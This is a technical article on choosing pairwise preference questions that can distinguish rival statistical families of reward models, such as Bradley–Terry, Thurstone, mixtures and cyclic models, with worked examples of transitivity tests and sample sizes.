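# Choosing pairwise preference questions that tell rival reward-model families apart

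## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the rival families

A reward model is a function that scores an item, such as a chatbot's reply or a few seconds of a simulated robot walking. Developers fit it to human judgments and then train an AI system to produce items that score higher. The judgments usually come from pairwise queries, which show a rater two items and ask which is better. Raters find it much easier to pick the better of two replies than to score each one consistently from day to day.

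Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such answers from non-experts to train agents on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. The standard method for training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has the same core. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes three steps. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, fit a reward model to pairwise answers, and then optimise the language model against that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

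Inferring scores from raters' answers requires an assumption about how people choose. A rater who picks reply A today may pick B tomorrow, so the assumption has to be a rule that turns scores into probabilities. A family is the set of all models that share one such rule and differ only in their parameter values. Several rival families often fit the same answers about equally well, so finding out which one describes a group of raters requires questions for which the families predict different choice probabilities.

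### From answers to scores

The predominant family is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). If two items have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

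Put another way, the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between the two scores. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising the negative log-likelihood

$$L(r) = -\sum_{\text{answers}} \log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}}).$$

Suppose ten raters compare A with B and seven choose A. If the model scores A and B equally, it gives each vote a probability of 0.5, and the total loss is 10 × 0.693, or 6.93. If it scores A one point above B, it gives A a probability of 0.731. Each vote for A then adds 0.313 to the loss and each vote for B adds 1.313, so the total falls to 6.13. The loss is lowest, at 6.11, when the gap is 0.847 and the model's probability for A is exactly 0.7.

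For one pair, this is a roundabout way of computing a percentage. It becomes useful across many pairs because they share the same $r$. In a language model's reward model, $r$ is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a reply, so answers about one pair shift the scores of other replies, including ones nobody has rated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns that the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Two raters can therefore give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the items and the other hates them all.

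The loss also has no definite value until someone specifies a model of the choice probabilities, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022).

### Three choices that define a family

Specifying a reward model means choosing what quantity the rater compares, how a difference in that quantity becomes a probability, and whether to use one score per item for all raters. Papers tend to make all three choices in a single line of algebra, but each can be changed independently of the others.

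For a single reply, the quantity compared is the reply's score. For a stretch of behaviour, the usual assumption is that raters compare the total reward collected. Knox and colleagues proposed instead that raters compare the quality of the decisions, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available at that moment.

Then comes the curve. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes the two classical options as one formula, $P(A \succ B) = F(r_A - r_B)$, where $F$ is a symmetric S-shaped curve. The logistic curve gives the Bradley–Terry model. The cumulative normal curve, $\Phi$, gives the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927:

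$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(r_A - r_B).$$

In Cattelan's running example, 303 economics students in Vienna compared six universities, two at a time, as places for a semester abroad. With Stockholm fixed at zero, the Thurstone estimates are 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, so the probability of preferring London to Paris is $\Phi(0.421)$, or 0.66.

Modellers seldom choose the curve based on what they know about raters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by assuming that the score difference follows a logistic distribution with a scale of one. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which presents a system for matching users with language models, prefers the normal curve because it combines neatly with Gaussian processes, a statistical tool that tracks uncertainty. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they don't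 establish which curve people's choices follow.

The single-scale assumption is by far the strongest of the three. Six universities make fifteen pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own preference probability. A single-scale family has to produce all fifteen probabilities from five numbers (six scores, minus one because the zero point is arbitrary). In general, as Fang and colleagues point out, $n-1$ parameters replace $n(n-1)/2$.

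One way to loosen this is to score responses separately on several scales, such as accuracy and tone. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) compares such models with single-score ones. If the weights on the scales never change, the weighted sum is just another single score. The family becomes a distinct rival only when the weights change from query to query, so that accuracy decides one comparison and tone the next. Raheja and Pochhi trace cyclic preferences, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, to these changes in weights. No single-scale family with a rising curve can reproduce a cycle, so cycles can be used to test that whole group of families.

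A family that allows cycles replaces scores with a learned function of both items. This changes the target of training as well as the fit. For example, if one system always scores 1 and another scores 0 four times in five and 6 otherwise, the second has the higher average, 1.2, but the first wins 59% of comparisons under Bradley–Terry probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) makes the general point that maximising reward and maximising the chance of winning can have different solutions even when the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly.

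The remaining rival keeps the scores but gives different raters different ones. In a mixture of $H$ groups, with shares $\omega_h$,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \omega_h \, \sigma\!\left(r_A^{(h)} - r_B^{(h)}\right).$$

If half the raters put A two points ahead and the other half put B two points ahead, the pooled answers split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) goes as far as fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user.

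### Three accounts of error

The curve is also a theory of why a person answers the same question differently on two occasions. Economists who study choices between gambles have three such theories, which Ray (2015) describes in *Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories*.

The simplest is the lapse, which economists call a tremble. The rater has a settled preference but sometimes answers inattentively or by mistake, equally often on easy and hard questions. Modellers can add lapses to any family. If a fraction $\lambda$ of answers are coin flips, the probability becomes $(1-\lambda)F(r_A - r_B) + \lambda/2$. With a lapse rate of 10%, even the most lopsided query yields no more than 95% agreement.

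Another account adds noise to a fixed judgment, so the noise often reverses close calls and rarely reverses clear ones. The Bradley–Terry model does this with logistic noise and the Thurstone model with normal noise. *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* notes that choices cannot show whether the noise is the rater's mistake or something the rater values that the analyst does not observe.

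On the random-preference account, the rater's preferences themselves vary from moment to moment, and each answer correctly reflects the rater's preferences at the time.

Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, gave participants the same gambles twice and found problems with all three models. Lapses alone generally performed poorly. Noise around a fixed judgment predicted that people would choose a plainly inferior gamble more often than they did, while random preferences predicted that they never would, and a few did. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, fitted combinations of the three to two samples of 46 people facing 90 choices each. Random preferences plus lapses performed best. It is unclear whether that result carries over to people comparing chatbot replies,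 but it gives some reason to doubt that Bradley–Terry noise accounts for all the variation in their choices.

Using the wrong model of error can reverse a conclusion about someone's preferences. In *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, Bhatia and Loomes (2017) imagine someone choosing between a sure 5 dollars and an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing. The person's attitude to risk varies around a mildly cautious average, and their responses are also noisy. They take the gamble 53% of the time, so an analyst who treats the majority choice as the underlying preference would wrongly call them a risk-seeker. The gamble wins more often because it looks far better to them in bold moods, when they nearly always take it, while the sure thing looks only slightly better in cautious moods, when noise often overturns the preference.

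### Mimicry and the limits of accuracy

Mimicry is the ability of one family to fit answers that another family produced. The Vienna students' answers show how close the fit can be. If each "no preference" counts as half a vote for each side, 65.7% prefer London to Paris and 71.9% prefer Paris to Stockholm. From those two figures alone, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 83.1% will prefer London to Stockholm, and the Thurstone model predicts 83.8%. The actual figure was 85.6%, with a sampling error of about two points. Three hundred students are far too few to distinguish the two models on this query.

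A mixture can reproduce any single Bradley–Terry model by giving every group the same scores, but a single Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce every mixture. A good fit may therefore be due more to a family's flexibility than to the raters. In *Assessing the distinguishability of models and the informativeness of data*, Navarro, Pitt and Myung (2004) criticised psychologists for judging models almost solely by their fit to experimental data, and looked instead at how well one model fits data generated by another.

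Developers of reward models more often report held-out accuracy, which is even less useful for telling the families apart. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines it in the usual way, as the share of unseen comparisons in which the winner has the higher score, with ties counting half. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing the logistic curve with the normal one while keeping the scores leaves it unchanged. Families that disagree about the quantity or the number of scales can differ in accuracy, but only if the test set contains pairs that they order differently. Ordinary test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, and if the families agree on those pairs, high accuracy supports them all equally.

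Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of this kind, strongly predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several finished replies. In RLHF training, however, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on that benchmark correlated negatively with how much reward models improved the language models they trained. It recommends testing on prompts close to those used in training.

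### How a wrong family leads to a wrong reward

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model returns scores even when the model's assumption is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, these scores minimise the average divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. The weights help to determine the reward when the model family is wrong, but they hardly matter when it is right, because the model can then match every compared pair at once.

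The same rater can produce different fitted rewards, depending on which pairs the developer asks about. For example, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.8. If the developer asks only about A versus B and B versus C, the model fits the answers perfectly and ranks A highest, but it predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. If the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, the model gives A, B and C equal scores.

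Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry formula holds automatically when, for a given prompt, the winning and losing replies come from independent sources, for example when one generator supplies "good" replies and another supplies "bad" ones. So a good fit to such synthetic data is no evidence about human raters.

It is harder to say how much damage to expect, and the most direct studies concern rewards inferred from demonstrations, in which people act instead of choosing between two items. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality hurt the inferred reward far more than the irrationality itself did. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can produce a very large error in the reward. Their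 adversarial construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. But they also proved that if the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the average error in the human model. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward for chocolate never makes a chocolate-lover more likely to choose vanilla. Many natural biases satisfy it, though they give a simple navigation problem that does not.

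Some mismatches are nearly harmless. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied what happens when raters judge decisions but the developer assumes that the raters add up reward. The fitted function is then not the reward, but if it is estimated perfectly, training on it leads to the same best behaviour as training on the reward. With estimation error it may not, and the harm depends on how much the fitted function gives the agent for going round in a loop.

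## What pairwise answers can and cannot separate

Some rival families would fit equally well even if raters answered every pair a million times, so no choice of pairwise queries can separate them, even though picking the wrong one can spoil the reward. A developer can usually find this out on paper before paying any raters.

### Identifiability of a family

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Here we want to identify the reward-model family itself. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, defines two theories of choice as equivalent for a kind of experiment if they admit exactly the same sets of choice probabilities. This definition applies directly to reward-model families.

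Pairwise preferences can be written as a table with one preference rate for every pair of items. Each reward-model family can produce some tables but not others. If two families can produce the same set of tables, pairwise answers cannot separate them. If one family can produce all of the other's tables plus others, the answers can rule out the smaller family but never the larger one. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the raters, because rival families often share some tables.

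Parameters can be unidentifiable without harming this exercise. For example, adding a constant to every score doesn't change any rate in the table.

The choice of pairs matters as well as the number of answers. Any S-shaped curve can match the rate for a single pair. A chain of pairs (A with B, B with C, C with D) doesn't test the curve either, because in a single-scale family the rates along a chain can take any values. The curve then determines all the other rates, so a developer who wants to test it has to close a loop, for example by also asking about A and C. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) built a test of whether answers fit a score-difference model with a given curve. The test covers only the pairs that were compared, because the answers don't show whether the others would fit. Cattelan points out that two studies can be combined only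 if they have at least one item in common, so separate batches of queries need to overlap too.

### The logistic curve against the normal curve

The smallest loop has three items. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, a property that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show is enough to define the model. The odds of A over B are 7 to 3, or 2.33, so the odds of A over C are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, which is a rate of 84.5%. Under the Thurstone model it is the positions on the normal curve that add up:

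$$P(A \succ C) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.7) + \Phi^{-1}(0.7)\right) = \Phi(1.049) = 0.853.$$

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone predictions differ by 0.8 percentage points. If Thurstone is right and the analyst already knows the first two rates exactly, an 80% chance of rejecting Bradley–Terry at the 5% level requires about 16,000 comparisons of A with C. That is about fifty times the number of students in the Vienna study.

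Steeper steps reduce the number of comparisons needed. If each step is 90%, the predictions are 98.8% and 99.5%, and about 1,500 comparisons are enough to tell them apart. The gap is slightly narrower than before, but answers to lopsided queries vary much less from sample to sample.

Lopsided queries are also the ones that lapses distort most. Suppose the Thurstone model is right, but 2% of answers are coin flips. If the observed rate for each step is still 90%, the rate among attentive answers must be 90.8%. The Thurstone model then predicts 99.6% for A over C among attentive answers, and lapses lower the observed rate to 98.6%. Bradley–Terry without lapses predicts 98.8%. The gap has shrunk to about 0.2 points and changed sign, so an analyst who didn't account for lapses would take these answers as support for Bradley–Terry. The two predictions coincide at a lapse rate of about 1.6%.

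| Rate for A over B and for B over C | Bradley–Terry: A over C | Thurstone: A over C | Comparisons needed | Thurstone with 2% lapses | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 16,000 | 85.1% | 26,000 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 2,500 | 94.9% | 7,200 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1,500 | 98.6% | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic, even for steps of 80%, which look the safest of the three, because they treat the first two rates as known exactly. If the analyst has to estimate all three rates from equal numbers of answers, the 70% design without lapses needs about 36,000 comparisons of each pair. The lapse rate is also unknown, and estimating it from the same three pairs leaves the test unable to separate the families, because three observed rates then have to determine two score gaps and a lapse rate. With 90% steps, both families can perfectly fit any rate for A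 over C between 90% and 98.8%. A fourth item would help, since it gives six rates for estimating four parameters. A few queries with an obvious answer would also help, since nearly every error on them is a lapse.

Earlier researchers also found these models hard to tell apart. Yellott recalls that Duncan Luce published a table in 1959 showing that his theory of choice, which reduces to Bradley–Terry for pairs, made predictions virtually identical to Thurstone's. In 1967, Chambers and Cox devised tests to distinguish the logistic and normal curves in yes-or-no data generally. Giles (2016), in *Choosing between logit and probit models*, describes their simulation results as rather discouraging because the tests needed relatively large samples to have much power.

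Stern (1990) showed in *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* that the two models are points on a single scale. In Stern's framework, each item collects points at random, at its own average rate, and the first to reach $r$ points wins. With $r = 1$ this is the Bradley–Terry model, and as $r$ grows it approaches Thurstone's. At $r = 2$, two 70% steps give 84.9% for A over C, about halfway between the two models' values. Stern later asked, *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992), where "linear" means that the preference rate depends only on the difference between two scores. The triangle shows that they are not equivalent in principle, but the fitted models are usually very similar in practice, according to Hamilton and colleagues, who cite Stern along with Chambers and Cox.

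Some curves are easier to tell apart. In Dawkins's 1969 model, which Yellott analyses, score differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. If A is preferred to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time, this model predicts that A is preferred to C 82.0% of the time. That is 2.5 points below the Bradley–Terry prediction, a difference that about 1,700 comparisons would reveal. Even so, Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's own pairwise data very well.

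Makur and Singh's result applies when the analyst has no particular rival in mind. With $n$ items and every pair compared $k$ times, the smallest typical departure from the family that any test can reliably detect is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. For a fixed number of items, halving this threshold takes four times as many answers per pair. Since the total number of answers grows with $n^2k$, an analyst with a fixed total can detect smaller departures by comparing a few items many times. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a test aimed at one named rival can do better.

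For most developers, though, telling these two curves apart is probably not worth the money. Swapping one for the other seldom changes which reply scores higher, and developers could use the same answers to test whether a single scale is adequate at all.

### What larger choice sets add

Yellott mainly asked how far Luce's and Thurstone's theories are the same. Luce's Choice Axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, they must still do so after milk is added to the menu. In Thurstone's theory, each option has a score plus normally distributed noise, and the person picks the option with the largest total. Replacing the normal distribution with any other gives a model of the same kind.

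In Thurstone's kind of model, the noise affects pairwise predictions only through the distribution of the difference between two items' noise. Yellott proved that two such models make the same predictions for pairs exactly when these difference distributions match, apart from a change of scale. When the difference is logistic, the model also matches Luce's on pairs. Double exponential noise, whose distribution is a lopsided bell with a long right tail, produces logistic differences, but Yellott showed that other kinds of noise do too. Pairwise answers can therefore confirm the logistic curve without showing what kind of noise produced it. Normal noise is an exception, because the differences can be normal only if the noise on each item is normal too.

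Under Luce's theory, choices among three items identify the noise distribution, because only double exponential noise satisfies the axiom for both pairs and triples. Yellott conjectured that triples would always determine the noise distribution, but gave a counterexample in a later note, in which two different kinds of noise produce identical choices among three items. The distribution can always be recovered if there is no limit on the size of the choice sets.

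A variant of one of Yellott's thought experiments shows where the extra information comes from. Someone choosing between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea takes coffee 70% of the time. Suppose the person is then offered two cups of each, and noise affects each cup separately. With double exponential noise, the person still takes coffee 70% of the time, and the same holds for any equal number of cups of each drink. With normal noise, the share rises to about 74%, because the better of two draws varies less than a single draw, which makes coffee's underlying advantage larger relative to the noise. Detecting that four-point difference would take only about 1,100 choices. But a person who sees that the cups are identical has no reason to judge them separately, so a real experiment would need different items of roughly equal quality.

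Triples can also distinguish Dawkins's model from a Thurstone model with Laplace-distributed differences, which pairs cannot do. Dawkins's model predicts that people choose the worst of three options exactly two-thirds as often as they choose it against the best one alone, however good the middle option is. Under any Thurstone model, people choose the worst option less often as the middle one improves.

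Other kinds of judgment can also help tell models apart. In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978), two undergraduates sorted eight sounds into eight categories of loudness. Their judgments did not differ significantly from the logistic Thurstone model's predictions but differed substantially from those of Luce's model, although the two models agree about pairs. Two listeners is a very small sample, but the experiment shows that changing the task can separate theories that more pairwise questions could not.

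Some models differ in ways that no set of pairwise choices can reveal. If the noise includes a component common to all the items, such as a rater's good mood, it raises every item's total equally and so doesn't affect any choice. The variance of the difference between two items depends on both their variances and their covariance, so many combinations of these values predict the same choices. Tsai, in *Remarks on the identifiability of Thurstonian paired comparison models under multiple judgment*, sorts such models into equivalence classes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) shows that the covariances are not unique, but that measures of dissimilarity derived from them are. An analyst can therefore safely report those measures, but should not interpret an individual covariance.

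### Cycles and concave likelihoods

Pairs are much better at testing whether one scale is enough, because single-scale families cannot produce cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) show in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that this holds for every model that adds independent, identically distributed noise to a score.

Items with fixed scores and independent noise can still produce a preference cycle if the noise is not identically distributed. Bradley Efron devised four dice that do this. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has six 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B two times in three, and B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A at the same rate. Each roll is the die's average plus independent noise, but the spread differs between dice. A cycle therefore rules out a common noise distribution, but each item may still have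 its own score.

Makhijani and Ugander also proved that no model with a concave log-likelihood can produce a cycle. A concave log-likelihood is shaped like a single hill, so a fitting algorithm that keeps climbing will reach the top. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models have this property in their scores, but families that allow cycles lack it and are therefore harder to fit.

Their theorem covers families that describe each item by a list of numbers and compute every preference rate from two such lists with the same function $f$. A short version of the proof goes as follows. Since $f(x,y) + f(y,x) = 1$, an item compared with its own copy wins half the time. Suppose $\log f$ is concave and A, B and C form a cycle, so that $f(A,B)$, $f(B,C)$ and $f(C,A)$ all exceed one half. Average the three comparisons. The first places hold A, B and C, and the second places hold B, C and A, so both average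 to the same point, $m$. Concavity then requires

$$f(m,m) \;\ge\; \left[f(A,B)\,f(B,C)\,f(C,A)\right]^{1/3} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2},$$

but $f(m,m)$ is exactly one half, which is a contradiction.

The paper's abstract extends this to any parametric model, which is too broad. A model that gives each pair its own free rate has a concave log-likelihood and can represent any cycle, but it cannot predict preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov add parameters for three-item cycles to the usual scores. They work mainly with graded comparisons, but the log-likelihood for binary choices is concave if the log-odds are a weighted sum of these parameters. However, different sets of cycle parameters can describe the same preferences. For example, six items form twenty triples, but the cyclic part of their preferences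 has only ten dimensions.

If a cyclic family covered by the theorem fits worse than expected, the fitting algorithm may have stopped at a local maximum below the global one, so the analyst should restart it from several points before rejecting the family. Developers of neural reward models lose little by allowing cycles, because the likelihood is not concave in a network's weights even without them.

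A family can also be too flexible for a small test to rule out. Makhijani and Ugander propose one in which each item has three attributes, noise affects each attribute separately, and the item ahead on at least two of them wins. This family can reproduce any preference rates among three items, so comparing only three items with one another cannot provide evidence against it.

### Intransitive preferences or random choice?

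Even a clear cycle in the answers leaves a question about the rater. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, compare two accounts. In the nontransitive one, the appeal of each option depends on what else is on the menu, and people choose options in proportion to their appeal. In the transitive one, each option has a value $v$ of its own, but people choose somewhat at random, as if they picked the probabilities $p$ that maximise

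$$\sum_a v_a p_a - C(p),$$

where $C$ is a convex function that makes some probabilities more costly than others. For two options, setting $C(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives the Bradley–Terry model.

Fosgerau and Rehbeck proved that the two accounts can generate exactly the same choice probabilities whenever the nontransitive preferences are continuous and satisfy a condition called cyclic monotonicity. One consequence of this condition is that improving an option while leaving the others unchanged never makes people choose it less often.

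A transitive model can produce a cycle because the proof treats each menu separately, so $C$ may differ from pair to pair. For example, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. The model can reproduce this if all three items have the same value and $1.39p$ is subtracted from the cost in each pair, where $p$ is the probability of choosing that pair's favourite. The log-odds of choosing the favourite are then 1.39 in every pair, which corresponds to a probability of 80%. The values are transitive, so the cycle comes entirely from the cost function.

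Arguably, this only moves the intransitivity to another term. If the cost function must be the same for every pair and treat both options alike, the more valuable option is always chosen more often, so cycles are impossible. The equivalence is therefore a reason to state such restrictions before collecting answers and to use the scores cautiously. If the cost function can favor one option by a different amount in each pair, any set of values fits the answers, so there is no definite reward to train on. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest that decision times or brain imaging might distinguish the accounts, though only with further assumptions about how those measurements relate to preference.

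### Which rivals pairs can separate

The table sorts the main contests by the least demanding evidence that could decide them, given unlimited answers.

| Rivals | Separable? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, normal and Laplace curves | By pairs | A closed loop of precisely measured rates, with lapses under control |
| One score with identical noise, and a family that allows cycles | By pairs | A majority cycle, if the raters have one |
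| Double exponential noise, and other noise with logistic differences | By larger choice sets | Choices among three items |
| Dawkins's model, and a Thurstone model with Laplace differences | By larger choice sets | How often people choose the worst of three items |
| Raters who each have cyclic preferences, and hidden groups that disagree | By other data | Repeated answers from the same raters |
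| Nontransitive preferences, and transitive random choice with a free cost function for each menu | By other data, at best | Decision times or brain imaging, plus assumptions linking them to preference |
| Independent noise, and the same noise plus a component common to all items | Not by any choices | None: the common component cancels |
| Covariances that imply the same distribution for every score difference | Not by any choices | None: the predictions are identical |

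## Answer patterns that a family forbids

Choice theorists have devised small sets of related questions for detecting combinations of preference rates that a family cannot produce. An analyst asks each question many times and checks the observed rates against an equation or an inequality, without having to fit a reward model.

The table lists the main designs. $p_{AB}$ is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, so $p_{BA} = 1 - p_{AB}$. The three transitivity conditions apply when $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half. "Hidden groups" means raters with different scores whose answers the analyst has pooled.

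| Design | Questions | Condition | A violation excludes | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A–B, B–C, A–C | $p_{AC} \ge \tfrac12$ | Every family in which the item with the higher score wins more often | Hidden groups; families that allow cycles |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | A–B, B–C, A–C | $p_{AC} \ge \min(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$ | Single-scale families; families in which difficulty of comparison behaves like a distance | Families with any difficulty for any pair; hidden groups; families that allow cycles |
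| Strong stochastic transitivity | A–B, B–C, A–C | $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$ | All single-scale families, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone | Families in which some pairs are harder to compare; hidden groups; families that allow cycles |
| Product rule | A–B, B–C, A–C | $p_{AB}\,p_{BC}\,p_{CA} = p_{BA}\,p_{CB}\,p_{AC}$ | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone; Bradley–Terry with lapses; all the looser families |
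| Quadruple condition | A–B, C–D, A–C, B–D | $p_{AB} \ge p_{CD}$ exactly when $p_{AC} \ge p_{BD}$ | Every family of the form $F(r_A - r_B)$ | Single-scale families that use more than the score difference; all the looser families |
| Repeated pair | A–B twice | Share of changed answers $= 2\,p_{AB}\,p_{BA}$ | One fixed rate for all raters and sessions, if answers are independent | Hidden groups; stable preferences plus errors |
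| Third option | A–B, then the best of A, B and C | The odds of A over B stay the same | Luce's theory of choice | Thurstone with normal noise; hidden groups |

### Three items and four conditions

Weak stochastic transitivity means that majority preferences form a ranking. The moderate and strong forms also limit how lopsided the majorities can be. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, links each form to a class of models. Strong transitivity goes with single-scale families, where $p_{AB} = F(u_A, u_B)$ rises with the score of A and falls with the score of B. The other two forms allow some pairs to be harder to compare than others:

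$$p_{AB} = F\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{c_{AB}}\right).$$

Here $c_{AB}$ is the difficulty of comparing A with B. In Si's example, a professor buying a laptop can easily compare two that differ only in colour, but finds it hard to compare two with different operating systems, speeds and storage. If difficulty behaves like a distance, then $c_{AC}$ is at most $c_{AB} + c_{BC}$, and the rates satisfy moderate transitivity. If any pair can have any difficulty, the rates are guaranteed to satisfy only weak transitivity. When raters have compared every pair, the converse also holds, apart from fine points about ties, so rates that satisfy either condition fit some model in the matching class.

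If A–B and B–C have the same rate, the moderate and strong conditions set the same bound for A–C, so the triple can't separate them. The two rates should therefore differ as much as possible. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes an extreme case. Someone who is indifferent between a trip to Rome and a trip to Paris will always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but will still choose it over Paris only half the time. Every single-scale family predicts that they will choose it over Paris nearly every time.

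The same trick should work with three chatbot replies: an original, a copy with one spelling mistake corrected, and a quite different reply of about the same quality. Suppose raters pick the corrected copy over the original 99% of the time and split evenly between the original and the different reply. A single-scale family then has to predict that raters will pick the corrected copy over the different reply at least 99% of the time. If the true rate is near 50%, ten answers would almost certainly show it, because the chance that the corrected copy wins eight or fewer times in ten is 98.9% at a rate of 50% and 0.4% at a rate of 99%.

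The product rule is much stricter. It restates the fact that Bradley–Terry odds multiply, so the log-odds sum to zero round the loop from A to B to C and back to A:

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0.$$

Taking exponentials gives the product rule in the table.

Singh and Davidov's example for graded comparisons, applied to log-odds, shows how large a cyclic tendency must be to violate each condition. Each step (A–B and B–C) has log-odds $\alpha + \beta$, where $\alpha$ is the transitive part and $\beta$ the cyclic part, and the outer pair, A–C, has log-odds $2\alpha - \beta$. The product rule fails whenever $\beta$ differs from zero, strong transitivity only when $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha/2$, and weak transitivity only when $\beta$ exceeds $2\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for instance, raters prefer A to B and B to C 78%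 of the time, and A to C 85% of the time. Strong transitivity holds, but Bradley–Terry predicts 92% for A over C. If $\alpha$ stays at 1, a majority cycle appears only when raters prefer A to B and B to C more than 95% of the time. A developer who finds no cycles has therefore learned very little about whether the Bradley–Terry model fits.

Because the product rule is so sensitive, lapses can break it. If every pair has the same lapse rate, preference rates still rise with the score difference, so strong transitivity and the quadruple condition still hold, but the product rule fails.

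Unequal error rates can cause more serious violations. In another of Birnbaum's examples, a person has a fixed ranking of A, B and C, but answers wrongly 10% of the time on A–B and B–C and 30% of the time on A–C. The person therefore chooses the higher-ranked item 90%, 90% and 70% of the time, which violates both strong and moderate transitivity. Weak transitivity still holds, as it does whenever every error rate is below one half. An analyst who sees a low rate for A–C should therefore check whether that question was unusually long or confusing.

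Hidden groups can also cause violations of strong transitivity. Si cites a snack experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. A population with four fixed rankings, in which 39% of people like Fruit Snacks best, reproduces all three figures without anyone finding a comparison difficult, so the figures need not mean that chocolate is hard to compare with fruit.

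### Four items and an unknown curve

With three items, an analyst cannot test whether preference rates depend only on score differences without assuming a particular curve. Some rising curve will fit any three rates in which the largest majority is the one preferring the top item to the bottom item. A test that works for any curve is useful because the logistic and normal curves are hard to tell apart.

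Four items provide one. Suppose $p_{AB} \ge p_{CD}$. If $F$ is a rising curve, then $r_A - r_B \ge r_C - r_D$. Adding $r_B - r_C$ to both sides gives

$$r_A - r_C \ge r_B - r_D,$$

and therefore $p_{AC} \ge p_{BD}$. The same steps work in reverse, which gives the quadruple condition.

A set of rates can pass strong transitivity on every triple and still fail this test. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60%, C to D 60%, A to C 75%, B to D 80% and A to D 85%. These rates pass strong transitivity because, in every triple, the first item beats the third by more than the first beats the second or the second beats the third. They fail this test because A beats B by more than C beats D, but A beats C by less than B beats D. No choice of scores and curve can produce these rates from score differences alone.

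Detecting a violation as small as this one takes many answers. An analyst who predicted this exact pattern would need nearly 900 answers to each of the four pairs for an 80% chance of confirming it at the 5% significance level, mainly because 75% and 80% are so close.

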